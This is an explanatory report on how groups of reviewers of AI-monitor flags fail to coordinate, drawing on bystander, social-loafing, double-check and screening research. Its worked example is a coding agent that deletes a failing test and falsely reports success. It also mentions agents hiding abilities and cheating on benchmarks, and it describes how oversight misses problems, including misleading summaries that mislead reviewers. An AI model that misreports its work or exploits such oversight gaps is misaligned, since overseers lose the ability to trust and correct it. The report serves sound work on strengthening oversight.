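# Coordination Failures Among Multiple Reviewers of AI Flags

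## What does it mean for several reviewers to share a queue of AI flags?

Companies that run AI systems use automated monitors to look for harmful or suspicious behaviour by their models. A monitor is usually an AI model itself. It reads conversations or the actions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser) and flags the ones that look wrong. Monitors make many mistakes, so a reviewer has to check which flags show a real problem. When there are too many flags for one reviewer, several share the work.

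Reviewers who share a queue depend on one another. A reviewer who leaves a flag alone may assume that a colleague will take it, and a reviewer who knows that a colleague will check the same flag may read it faster. These failures are older than AI, and most of the evidence about them comes from inspection experiments, content moderation, code review, medicine and computer security. Little comes from AI monitoring.

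### The path of a flag

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) describes an agent asked to update a set of integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. The agent failed to convert one test, deleted it, and then reported the tests as converted. Suppose a company's monitor flags this session.

A flag usually comes with some information. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. After each response, the model that wrote it receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. Its answer gives the kind of harm, a priority score for human review, whether the model refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

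Next the flag enters a queue. Any reviewer in the group may take the next item from a shared queue, while the items in an assigned queue belong to one named reviewer. A shared queue may let a reviewer claim a flag by visibly marking it so that others leave it alone. Some companies also give each flag an owner, one reviewer who is responsible for seeing it through to a decision even if others also work on it.

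The reviewer may be a person or another AI system, and people often see only the flags that remain after AI systems have sorted them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Anthropic of roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, of which people read about 50.

The reviewer who opens the session with the deleted test has to confirm the flag as a real problem or dismiss it as harmless. If the reviewer cannot tell whether the test was obsolete, it makes sense to escalate the flag, meaning pass it to someone with more expertise or authority, here the engineer in charge of that code. Even if the engineer confirms the problem, the test stays deleted until someone with the authority to act restores it, and that person may also need to limit what the agent can change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that reviewers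 need the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke its access to tools and roll back its actions.

A miss is a real problem that a monitor flagged but reviewers did not confirm, either because nobody reviewed the flag or because those who did judged it harmless. Problems that the monitor never flagged don't count as misses. Zhang, Xia and colleagues describe a monitor that, on the model Claude Fable 5, flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful. However reviewers are organized, they will not see the other 22% unless another tool adds those conversations to the queue.

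### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a good monitor fills its queue mostly with harmless actions, because they are so much more common than harmful ones. A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that a rate of 0.01 produces one false alarm in 100 harmless actions, and 10,000 in a million. If there were also 100 real problems and the monitor caught every one, the queue would hold 10,100 flags, and about one in a hundred would be real.

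Most flags are false alarms even when problems are much more common than that. Selena Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI models as auditors of agent transcripts that people had already labelled. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the cheating on benchmark tasks and around 80% of the cases in which an agent hid its abilities. If 2% of 1,000 sessions are bad, an auditor that catches 80% of bad sessions at a 5% false-positive rate flags 16 of the 20 bad sessions and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so about three in four flags are false alarms. Because the two studies looked at different behaviours, this calculation is an illustration and not a forecast.

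The ratio can be far worse. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet during tests and training. A first automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and re-identified the four incidents that the company already knew about. The first scan was deliberately broad and picked up things like web addresses, so everyday monitoring should have a better ratio.

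A company could make its monitor stricter about what it flags, but then more real problems would never reach the queue. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice at a firm that generates video advertisements, where AI judges flag defects and people make the decision. Defects were common, and about half the flags from the judge that checks the product's appearance were right. With a stricter setting, 71% of its flags would have been right, but it would have caught only 15 of 29 defective scenes. The firm kept the looser setting because a missed defect can reach customers, while a false flag takes one click to reject. A company looking for dangerous behaviour has even more reason to choose the looser setting, and its reviewers then spend most of their day on harmless material.

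### Two rates and a worked example

Two numbers describe how well a single review works. The detection rate is the share of real problems that the review confirms. The false-confirmation rate is the share of harmless flags that it confirms by mistake. Both are needed to judge a review, since a reviewer who confirmed every flag would have a detection rate of 100% but would also confirm every harmless flag.

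In a hypothetical example, a company's monitor raises 1,000 flags a day, 10 of which are real problems. Five reviewers can each do 240 reviews a day, for a total of 1,200. A review has an 80% chance of catching a real problem and a 10% chance of wrongly confirming a harmless flag.

If every flag gets exactly one review, the group confirms 8 of the 10 real problems and 99 of the 990 harmless flags on an average day. About one in thirteen of those 107 confirmed flags points to a real problem, so a confirmation in this queue is a reason to look further but far from proof of wrongdoing.

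A reviewer who completes 240 reviews in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. Agarwaal and colleagues found that reviewing a 15-second advertisement took a median of 2.9 minutes without AI findings on the screen and 4.1 minutes with them. Two minutes would be enough for a short conversation or a summary, but agent transcripts can be much longer. Hall and Thompson mention an investigation of about 1,300 transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

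A real company would also have trouble learning its detection rate. A false confirmation tends to be discovered when somebody follows it up, but a wrongly dismissed flag looks the same in the records as a rightly dismissed one. The usual remedy is to place known problems, called seeded cases, in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends such tests for human oversight of agents.

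### Dividing the work and checking it twice

A company may want several reviewers because there are too many flags for one person. The reviewers then divide the work, and any overlap is waste. Or it may want several because a single reviewer makes mistakes. In that case the overlap is deliberate, since a second person looking at the same flag can catch what the first missed. This check is strongest when the second review is blind, meaning the reviewer does not know the first verdict.

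Both aims draw on the same 1,200 reviews. Reviewing each flag once takes 1,000 of them and leaves 200. Reviewing each flag twice would take 2,000 reviews and nine reviewers instead of five, so the company has to choose which flags get a second review. The 200 spare reviews would cover all 107 confirmed flags and remove most of the false confirmations. But the two missed problems are among the 893 dismissed flags, and 200 reviews would cover fewer than a quarter of those.

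An unplanned second review may catch something, but it is a poorer use of two minutes than reviewing an unread flag. In the example, 1% of flags are real and a review catches 80% of those, so a first review has a 0.8% chance of catching a real problem. A second review helps only if the flag is real, the first reviewer missed it and the second catches it. If the two reviewers' errors are unrelated, the chance of that is 1% × 20% × 80%, or 0.16%, a fifth as high.

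### How a group of reviewers can fail

The simplest failure is that nobody takes the flag. The session with the deleted test arrives late on a Friday, five reviewers see it in the shared list, and each goes home assuming that someone on the next shift will open it. One cause is what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less duty to act when others could act too. Flags also go unread when reviewers don't have time for all of them, and then the company needs more reviewers or fewer flags. The five reviewers in the example have time for every flag, so any flag they leave unread is a failure of coordination.

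Two reviewers may also take the same flag without knowing it. They open the session within a minute of each other and read it to the end, and the second to finish finds a verdict already there. This is a collision, a term that Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, use for the same event among volunteer moderators on Reddit. Collisions use up reviews that could have gone to unread flags. If 300 of the day's 1,200 reviews go to flags that a colleague has already reviewed, only 900 flags get any review, and the remaining 100 will contain, on average, one of the ten real problems.

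Reduced effort is harder to see, because every flag still gets its reviews. If a company requires two people to sign off on each dismissal, the first may skim the session because a colleague will read it later, and the second may skim it because someone already has. The log then shows two reviews, although neither person read the session carefully. Psychologists use the term social loafing for putting less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone. It does the most damage where a company has paid for double checks and relies on them.

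Reviewers who share a queue can each skip the same hard case. Suppose a reviewer cannot tell whether a chemistry question comes from a student or from someone planning an attack, so she skips it, and the next three reviewers do the same. Each of them may be right to doubt their own judgement, but skipping returns the flag to the queue, often with no sign that anyone found it difficult. Escalating the flag would send it to a particular person who can settle it.

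Reviewers sometimes reach conflicting verdicts on the same flag. One decides that the agent deleted a test to hide a failure and suspends the agent, while another reads the same session, decides that the test was obsolete, and dismisses the flag. This disagreement is useful information about a doubtful case. It becomes a coordination failure if the company has no way to settle it and the outcome depends on who clicked last.

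Reviewers can also agree and all be wrong. For example, two reviewers might each read the agent's closing summary, which wrongly lists every test as converted, without opening the record of changed files. Their verdicts match, but the second review added nothing. Reviewers' errors are correlated when they occur on the same items more often than chance would produce. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer does not prevent correlated errors here, because both relied on the same misleading summary.

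### What can go wrong with only one reviewer

A reviewer who works alone can still get tired, grow careless or trust a machine too much. Like coordination failures, these problems increase the number of misses, but clearer ownership or a better system for claiming flags will not fix them.

Agarwaal and colleagues saw what looks like fatigue in one reviewer, who checked 60 advertisements without seeing AI findings. The reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes over the first 20 advertisements, 21% over the next 20 and 12% over the last 20, while the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. Two weeks earlier, with AI findings displayed, the same person had marked these advertisements at a steady rate, so the later ones were not obviously better. This was an exploratory analysis of one person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who misses more dangerous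 actions as the load grows, but this decline is an assumption of the simulation.

Long runs of harmless items may have a similar effect. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that employees were weak reviewers of the commands its coding agent asked them to approve. The company thought this was probably because nearly all such reviews turn up nothing malicious, so people stop being careful.

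It is harder to show that a reviewer trusts a machine too much. The reviewer whose marks faded marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with AI findings on the screen and 19% of scenes without them. The AI may have pointed out defects the reviewer would have missed, or the reviewer may have accepted false alarms. Agarwaal and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed to the difference.

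In a group, this individual weakness can become a shared one. In scenes that more than one reviewer saw, 26 of the 29 product problems that the AI judge had not flagged were reported by only one reviewer. Of the 260 problems that it had flagged, only 30 were reported by just one reviewer. The AI findings brought the reviewers into agreement, and would do so whether the findings were right or wrong. A company that shows two reviewers the same AI assessment therefore cannot treat their matching verdicts as independent opinions.

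## Why might a reviewer do less when others are reviewing too?

Psychologists distinguish diffusion of responsibility, which affects whether a person acts at all, from social loafing, which affects how hard the person tries. A company that names an owner for each flag may prevent inaction and still get careless reviews.

Economists have another explanation for inaction, which doesn't depend on anyone's sense of duty. If a job is unpleasant and any member of the group can do it, each member has a reason to wait and hope that a colleague will.

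### The seizure experiment

In 1964 the New York Times reported that 38 people watched the murder of Kitty Genovese and none intervened. Later work has questioned that account, but the report prompted Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, to test whether the number of witnesses was part of the reason no one helped.

Seventy-two students, tested one at a time, each sat alone in a room and joined what seemed to be a group discussion over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went quiet. The intercom carried only one voice at a time, so the student could not find out what the other listeners were doing.

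Of the students who thought they alone could hear the victim, 85% reported the seizure before his voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. The average response time rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166 across the three groups. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students), but the differences were too large to attribute to chance.

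Darley and Latané suggested three reasons: the listeners shared the duty to help, they would share any blame, and each could suppose that someone else had already gone for help. They did not think the students who stayed put were indifferent, because many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Students who thought others were listening said this had not affected what they did, so a company probably cannot find out whether its reviewers rely on one another just by asking them.

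### Why a larger group may still help

When there are more bystanders, each can be less likely to help without leaving the victim worse off. If each of n people acts independently with probability P, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − P)^n. Darley and Latané used this formula to estimate how real groups would have done. Based on the share of students who had reported by the end of the seizure, the victim's chance of getting help would be 85% with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five.

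A group of five bystanders is as likely to help as a lone bystander if each member helps with a probability of about 32%. In the experiment this probability was 31%, so the extra people almost exactly made up for each person's greater reluctance. But groups were slower to help. Forty-five seconds into the seizure, a lone bystander would have helped in about half of cases and a group of five in none. Such a delay may matter a lot if a flagged agent is still running, though it matters little if the flagged conversation has already ended.

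Later evidence is somewhat more favorable to groups. *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* (Stalder, 2008) re-examined a 1981 review of the bystander experiments and corrected a small error in it. When bystanders were apart but knew of one another, the victim's chance of getting help averaged 82% with one bystander and 89% with a group, and that chance rose with group size. When bystanders could see or talk to one another, group size made no clear difference. In both settings, each person was less likely to help as the number of others increased. Stalder found the same pattern in three studies of requests for help sent by email or over the internet, which are more similar to a review queue than a seizure is.

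Reviewers may do less when others are reviewing too because they see others doing nothing and conclude that nothing is wrong. A shared queue could have this effect if it shows how long each flag has waited. A reviewer who notices that four colleagues have passed over a flag since the morning might decide that it isn't important.

The formula also assumes that reviewers act independently, which is doubtful for a queue, where they may all skip the same hard flag for the same reason. Adding another reviewer with the same habits and training will then do little for that flag, even if it helps with the others.

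### When bystanders hold back less

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect was smaller in dangerous situations, when a perpetrator was present, and when the bystanders were not strangers. It was also smaller when the other bystanders were ordinary participants rather than actors told to do nothing. Fischer and colleagues think danger matters because people recognize dangerous emergencies faster and are less likely to doubt they are real.

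An experiment led by Peter Fischer, which The Psychologist described, shows how much less likely people can be to help when they aren't alone. Participants saw a man on video become aggressive towards a woman. Some watched alone, and others sat with an actor who shrugged and said they didn't want to get involved. When the man was small, 50% of those alone went to help, against 6% of those with the actor. When he was large and menacing, the figures were 44% and 40%.

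Review queues meet some of the conditions that weaken the effect but not others. Reviewers are usually colleagues rather than strangers, which should weaken it. But a flag seldom looks like an emergency, and in the example of 1,000 flags a day, only one in a hundred is real. A reviewer who skips a flag can correctly assume that it is almost certainly harmless.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from street cameras. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied 219 recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. Bystanders counted as intervening if they tried to calm the conflict, for example by stepping between the parties, pulling an aggressor away or comforting a victim. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and the odds that someone intervened were 1.1 times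 as high with each additional bystander.

This is strong evidence against the idea that crowds usually stand by, but it does not show that individuals feel as responsible in a crowd as they do alone, which Philpot and colleagues point out they did not test. In a typical recording, just under four of about 16 bystanders intervened, so most still did nothing. The street also favours action more than a queue does, since everyone there could see the fight and when others stepped in.

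### Trying less hard on shared work

In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) measured students' effort by how much noise they made. In the first experiment, men tested six at a time clapped and cheered as loudly as they could, alone or with others, while a meter recorded the sound. Pairs produced 71% of what their members could produce separately, groups of four produced 51%, and groups of six produced 40%.

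Some of this loss came from poor coordination. People who shout together don't peak at the same moment or face the same way, and their sound waves partly cancel out. To separate this loss from loafing, the researchers ran a second experiment with blindfolds and with headphones that played loud noise, so that a student could believe he was shouting with others while shouting alone. Students who thought one other person was shouting produced 82% of their solo output, and those who thought five others were shouting produced 74%. Real groups of six produced 36% of their members' combined solo output. Across both group sizes, Latané and colleagues attributed about half of the loss to loafing and half to poor coordination.

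Latané and colleagues considered several causes of loafing. People might expect others to slack off and cut their own effort to match, or they might aim for a noise that was just loud enough, although this seemed unlikely when the experimenters kept asking for maximum volume. The explanation that matters most for reviewers is that nobody could tell how much each person had contributed to a group's noise, so people got only a fraction of the credit for shouting harder and could ease off unnoticed. The researchers reasoned that loafing should disappear if each person's output could be identified and rewarded, but these two experiments did not test that.

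Shouting is very different from reading transcripts, but Latané and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people judged poems and editorials. Participants reported less mental effort when they were among other unidentifiable evaluators than when they alone were responsible. These are self-reports, so they do not show how many errors a loafing reviewer would miss.

### The volunteer's dilemma

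Economists explain this with a game that *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced. Each of n people gains a benefit b if at least one of them acts. Anyone who acts bears a cost c, which is smaller than b, and nobody knows what the others are doing. A person alone will always act, since b − c is greater than zero. In a group, everyone would prefer that someone else bear the cost.

Suppose that everyone behaves in the same way and stays passive with probability q. A person who acts is sure of b − c. A person who stays passive gets b unless all n − 1 others are passive too, so the expected gain is b × (1 − q^(n−1)). If acting paid more, everyone would act, and if staying passive paid more, nobody would. The group can therefore settle on a q between 0 and 1 only if the two choices are worth the same:

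b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/b, so each person stays passive with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). Nobody acts if all n are passive, which happens with probability q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, so that c/b = 0.2, the results are:

| People in the group | Chance that each stays passive | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
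| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

Adding people makes the outcome worse because they all adjust to one another. Whatever the size of the group, the chance that everyone else stays passive is c/b, or 20%. The chance that nobody acts is 20% multiplied by the chance that the remaining person is also passive, which rises towards 100% as the group grows. Inaction therefore becomes more likely with each added person but never exceeds 20%. Each person expects to gain b − c, the same as a person working alone, so adding people brings no benefit.

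The game has other stable outcomes, in which one particular person acts and everyone else correctly relies on them to do so. These outcomes are better for the group, but Diekmann (1993) notes that people usually cannot reach them without coordination. A rota or a named owner would provide that coordination, and Meta has tested a version of this idea in code review.

In *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, Bergstrom (2012) changed the game so that only one volunteer has to do the job. The chance that nobody volunteers still rises with the size of the group. A queue that lets only one reviewer open each flag could therefore prevent duplicate work and still leave flags unread.

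### How people play the game

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found in the laboratory that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But the share of groups with no volunteer fell as groups grew, though the theory predicts a rise. The results fit a version of the theory in which people's choices are partly random. If everyone sometimes volunteers at random, a large group will nearly always include at least one volunteer.

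In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) added time to the game. One participant lost money every second until a bystander paid a fixed amount to stop the loss. Most lone bystanders paid at once. With two bystanders, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer. Campos-Mercade argues that they delayed because they hoped someone else would pay. On this account, a weaker sense of duty could explain why people in groups help less often, but not why they help later.

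The participants who were losing money nevertheless got help sooner and more often in the larger groups. About 30% of bystanders never helped. If that share holds generally, a person who depends on one random bystander has a 30% chance of getting someone who never helps. With four random bystanders, the chance that all of them are like this is under 1%.

A field experiment on paid content rating most closely resembles a review queue. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people through an online job platform to check 30 user comments for hate speech. They then offered each worker a second round of 30 comments. If at least one member of a team did the second round, everyone on the team got a €0.90 bonus. The workers did not learn whether a teammate had volunteered.

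Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. About 93% could recall the team's size afterwards, so they had not simply overlooked it. They also responded to incentives, since more people took the second round when their pay depended only on their own choice. Workers who expected a teammate to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of the prediction for this game.

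The purpose of the work seems to have made the difference. The ratings were for real research on hate speech. When Hillenbrand and colleagues told other workers that the extra round had no use beyond the money, people in larger teams did volunteer less. This is encouraging for companies whose reviewers believe the work matters, but it may be less so where reviewers have seen thousands of false alarms and never heard what became of the flags they confirmed.

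Steady volunteering also has a drawback. If each worker independently has a 50% chance of volunteering, about one in eight teams of three will have no volunteer, while a team of 300 will have about 150 people doing a job that needed one.

### How well the game fits paid review

The volunteer's dilemma fits best when one review is enough to settle a flag and reviewers can't see who has taken it, as with a shared list without claims or a flag that one shift leaves for the next. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) shows that when players can watch one another, each has to decide how long to wait before volunteering. A flag can therefore sit unclaimed even when claims are visible, because everyone is waiting.

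A salaried reviewer earns the same for an hour of reading whichever flags she opens, so an ordinary flag may have almost no cost to her. But if the company counts completed reviews, a 20-minute transcript takes up time in which she could have completed ten ordinary two-minute flags. In the game with five reviewers, a flag with c/b = 0.05 goes unread 2% of the time and one with c/b = 0.5 goes unread 42% of the time. Real groups do better than the game predicts, so these figures aren't forecasts, but they suggest that the neglected flags will be mostly long, difficult or distressing ones. An average over the whole queue could hide this. Hillenbrand and colleagues found that cost made little difference, but all their workers faced the same short task.

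The benefit to an individual reviewer may be small too. Catching a real problem in time helps the company and perhaps the public, but she may gain nothing she would notice. If b is smaller than c for her, she would skip the flag even if she were the only reviewer. Reorganizing the group would not change that, but a clear duty to read the flag, backed by checks, might.

The game assumes that identical people meet once and cannot talk. Reviewers meet every day, differ in skill and conscientiousness, and can agree to take turns with the unpleasant flags. Working together repeatedly makes these agreements easier to keep, because colleagues notice who never takes a long transcript. It can also teach bad habits, since a reviewer who skips a flag and hears nothing more about it learns that skipping is safe. These experiments all involved people, so researchers have had to test separately whether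 AI agents also hold back.

Measuring each reviewer's work should reduce loafing, but only if the measure reflects how carefully they reviewed. Review software usually records who handled each flag, so reviewers are much easier to identify than the students in the shouting experiment. But the record doesn't show whether a reviewer read the whole transcript, so reviewers can still loaf even when two people sign off on each dismissal. Inspection experiments have measured how much the extra check helps in that case.

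## Do two checkers catch more than one?

If two reviewers each catch 80% of real problems and their mistakes are unrelated, together they should catch 96%. The first misses 20%, and the second misses a fifth of those, which leaves 4%. In general, n independent reviewers who each have a detection rate of d together catch 1 − (1 − d)^n of the problems.

The gain disappears if working as a pair makes both reviewers careless enough. A pair does no better than one 80% reviewer if each member's catch rate, d, falls to about 55%, where (1 − d)^2 = 0.2. If each rate falls only to 70%, the pair still catches 91%.

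Larger groups are more fragile. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three still beat one person, but bigger crews eventually do worse. The 80% reviewer shows the same pattern if each added colleague takes 15 percentage points off everyone's detection rate:

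| Reviewers | Each one catches | Together they catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 65% | 88% |
| 3 | 50% | 88% |
| 4 | 35% | 82% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% |

The 15 points are an assumption, and real reviewers may lose more or less than that.

Even two careful reviewers may catch fewer than 96% of problems, because some problems are hard for everyone. Suppose that seven of the ten daily problems in the earlier example are obvious enough that anyone catches them, and that each reviewer has a one-in-three chance of catching each of the other three. One reviewer still catches eight on average, but two catch about 8.7 rather than 9.6.

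A second reviewer can also add false confirmations. If a company treats a flag as real whenever either reviewer confirms it, two independent reviewers who each wrongly confirm 10% of harmless flags will together confirm 19% of them. In the example, that raises false confirmations from 99 to about 188 a day.

### Two people watching one machine

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested whether two people supervise an automated system better than one. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to monitor a controller that reported the state of a reaction chamber and the action it was about to take. Participants could check each report by opening two readings. Some did this alone, while others believed that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same controller and that only the team's result would count. Neither partner could see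 what the other had found.

On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports, while people with a partner each checked 85. Pairs covered 125 reports, counting a report as checked if either partner checked it. The difference between 125 and 112 was small enough to be chance, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest gain. Two people who each checked 112 reports, chosen independently, would have covered about 137.

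The controller in that experiment never failed, so the results show how often people checked but not what they would have caught. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) measured both. Participants worked alone, with a partner and expecting only a team evaluation, or with a partner and expecting feedback on their own performance. Those who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than one person's. If a reviewer who normally catches 80% of failures caught a quarter fewer, the rate would fall to 60%. Two such reviewers would together catch 84% if their errors were unrelated, only four percentage points more than one reviewer working alone.

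When participants in pairs expected individual feedback, each monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs then did better than individuals. The feedback was due only after the experiment, so expecting it was enough to keep people working. A company that wanted the same effect would need to be able to tell what each reviewer had missed.

### Checking after a colleague

Reviewers of AI flags usually work one after the other, and the second may or may not see the first one's verdict. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarizes two experiments on this arrangement, which Cymek and Manzey published in 2022 as *Sequential human redundancy*. Participants had three tasks at once, including checking the quality of chemicals, which they did either alone or as the first or second of two checkers.

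Neither checker put in less effort when the second did not see the first's verdicts. Second checkers who saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner verified much less and caught fewer of the remaining defects, and they didn't put the effort they saved into their other tasks. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments, so a second check helped even when the checker put less effort into it.

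Cymek then repeated the comparison without the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. They had to sharpen each image patch by patch with the mouse, which let the computer record where they looked and for how long. Only one image in ten contained an E.

In the first of these experiments, with 60 people, the second inspectors did not see the first inspectors' decisions. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%. Two independent inspectors who each find 40% would together find 64%, so there was no sign of loafing. Pairs also made more false alarms, an average of 3.0 across the 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

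In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that they thought a partner had made. Cymek had scripted these marks to show every target in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. In the last quarter they found 3.1 of the nine unmarked targets, almost the same as the 3.2 that people found alone. The pairs found 6.1, but they existed only in the analysis, which combined the results of people who had never exchanged marks. The experiment therefore can't show how a second inspector would respond to a real partner who missed more than half the targets, as the first inspectors did.

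Seeing the first verdict did more harm in the 2022 experiments than in the 2024 ones. Cymek suspects that workload explains the difference, because people doing several tasks at once have more reason to rely on a partner, but no experiment has varied workload alone. The partner's record seems to matter too. In an older study that Cymek describes, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, while people who followed a less reliable colleague did not.

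One advantage of showing the first verdict may be that it makes the first reviewer's work visible to a colleague. In the 2024 experiment, first inspectors who knew a partner would see their marks spent longer on each image than people working alone, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

### Checking after a machine

When an AI system sorts flags before people see them, the human reviewer is a second checker working after a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, set up a similar arrangement with a robot arm. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards on which the robot appeared to have marked the defects already. The researchers had actually prepared the marks in advance. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but five defects in the last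 80 images were unmarked.

People teamed with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while people working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered nearly all of its surface and rated their own effort as high. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch think the robot's partners looked at the defects without really taking them in. If so, a company could not detect the problem by recording how long its reviewers spend on a transcript or how far they scroll.

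Five defects and 42 students are a small sample. People might also relax in the same way after 240 correct answers from any tool, so the result may be due more to the robot's perfect record than to being in a team. A company would have the same problem under either explanation.

The robot and its human partner together still did better than a person alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and its partner found about three of the other five. People working alone found about 77, or 80%. The partner helped, but less than a solo test would suggest, catching 66% of the defects the robot missed, while people working alone caught 85% of them. A company may similarly overestimate its reviewers if it tests them on unsorted flags and then has them work behind an AI that is nearly always right.

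### Double checks of medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. The practice is decades old, but there is little good evidence about whether it works. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only 13 studies that met their criteria, and rated three of them as good. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient, which does not mean that second checks are useless.

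The largest trial in their review covered 129,234 doses on three Australian geriatric wards. It recorded 3.0 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.1 with two, or about one error prevented for every 1,200 second checks. That estimate is rough because the trial relied on voluntary reports for some kinds of error, and errors became less common on every ward as the study went on. In a much smaller simulation, researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Under a single-check rule, 9% of nurses noticed the wrong dose and 54% noticed the wrong drug. With a double check, the figures were 33% and 100%. But the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care with one of them.

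Part of the difficulty is that "double check" can mean very different things. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the answer and the second confirms it. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they had distinguished the two. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses give medicines to children in hospital. Primed checks were very common, but errors were no less frequent or serious with them than with single checks.

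A check can fail even when two people do it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error.

Nurses also skip checks. In the studies that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, nurses followed the double-checking rule for between 52% and 97% of doses. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a more recent review, gives reasons including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. It also warns that a signature for a completed check does not prove that the check was independent or attentive.

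The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, agreed with Koyama and colleagues that good studies were scarce, but argued that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively. That seems reasonable, since the clearest negative result is about primed checks. For AI flags, that result is a reason to be wary of a common and convenient design, in which the second reviewer opens a flag and finds a colleague's note saying that the deleted test was obsolete. The note primes the reviewer, just as hearing the dose read out primes the nurse.

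### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening offers better data. Like flag reviewers, mammogram readers look for rare problems among many harmless cases, but they later learn about many of the cancers they missed. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covers 1.1 million women at 43 centres in England. Two readers examined each woman's mammograms and decided whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagreed, a third reader or a group made the decision.

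Their counts allow a rough comparison with single reading. The full process found 9,656 cancers, and the first readers had recommended recall in 8,783 of those cases. The rest of the process added about 10%, or one cancer for about every 1,300 second readings. It also reduced false alarms. The first readers wanted to recall 58,863 women, but the centres recalled 45,768 after doing second readings and settling disagreements.

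This comparison probably overstates the benefit of double reading slightly. If only the first reader suspected a cancer and the third reader overruled her, screening missed it, so it isn't counted among the cancers she found. She also knew that a colleague would read the same images, and might have been more careful if she had been reading alone. An earlier analysis that Cooper and colleagues cite found that cancers caught only by second readers were smaller and of lower grade. Some of those might never have harmed the patient, so the benefit may be smaller than the 10% rise in cancers found suggests.

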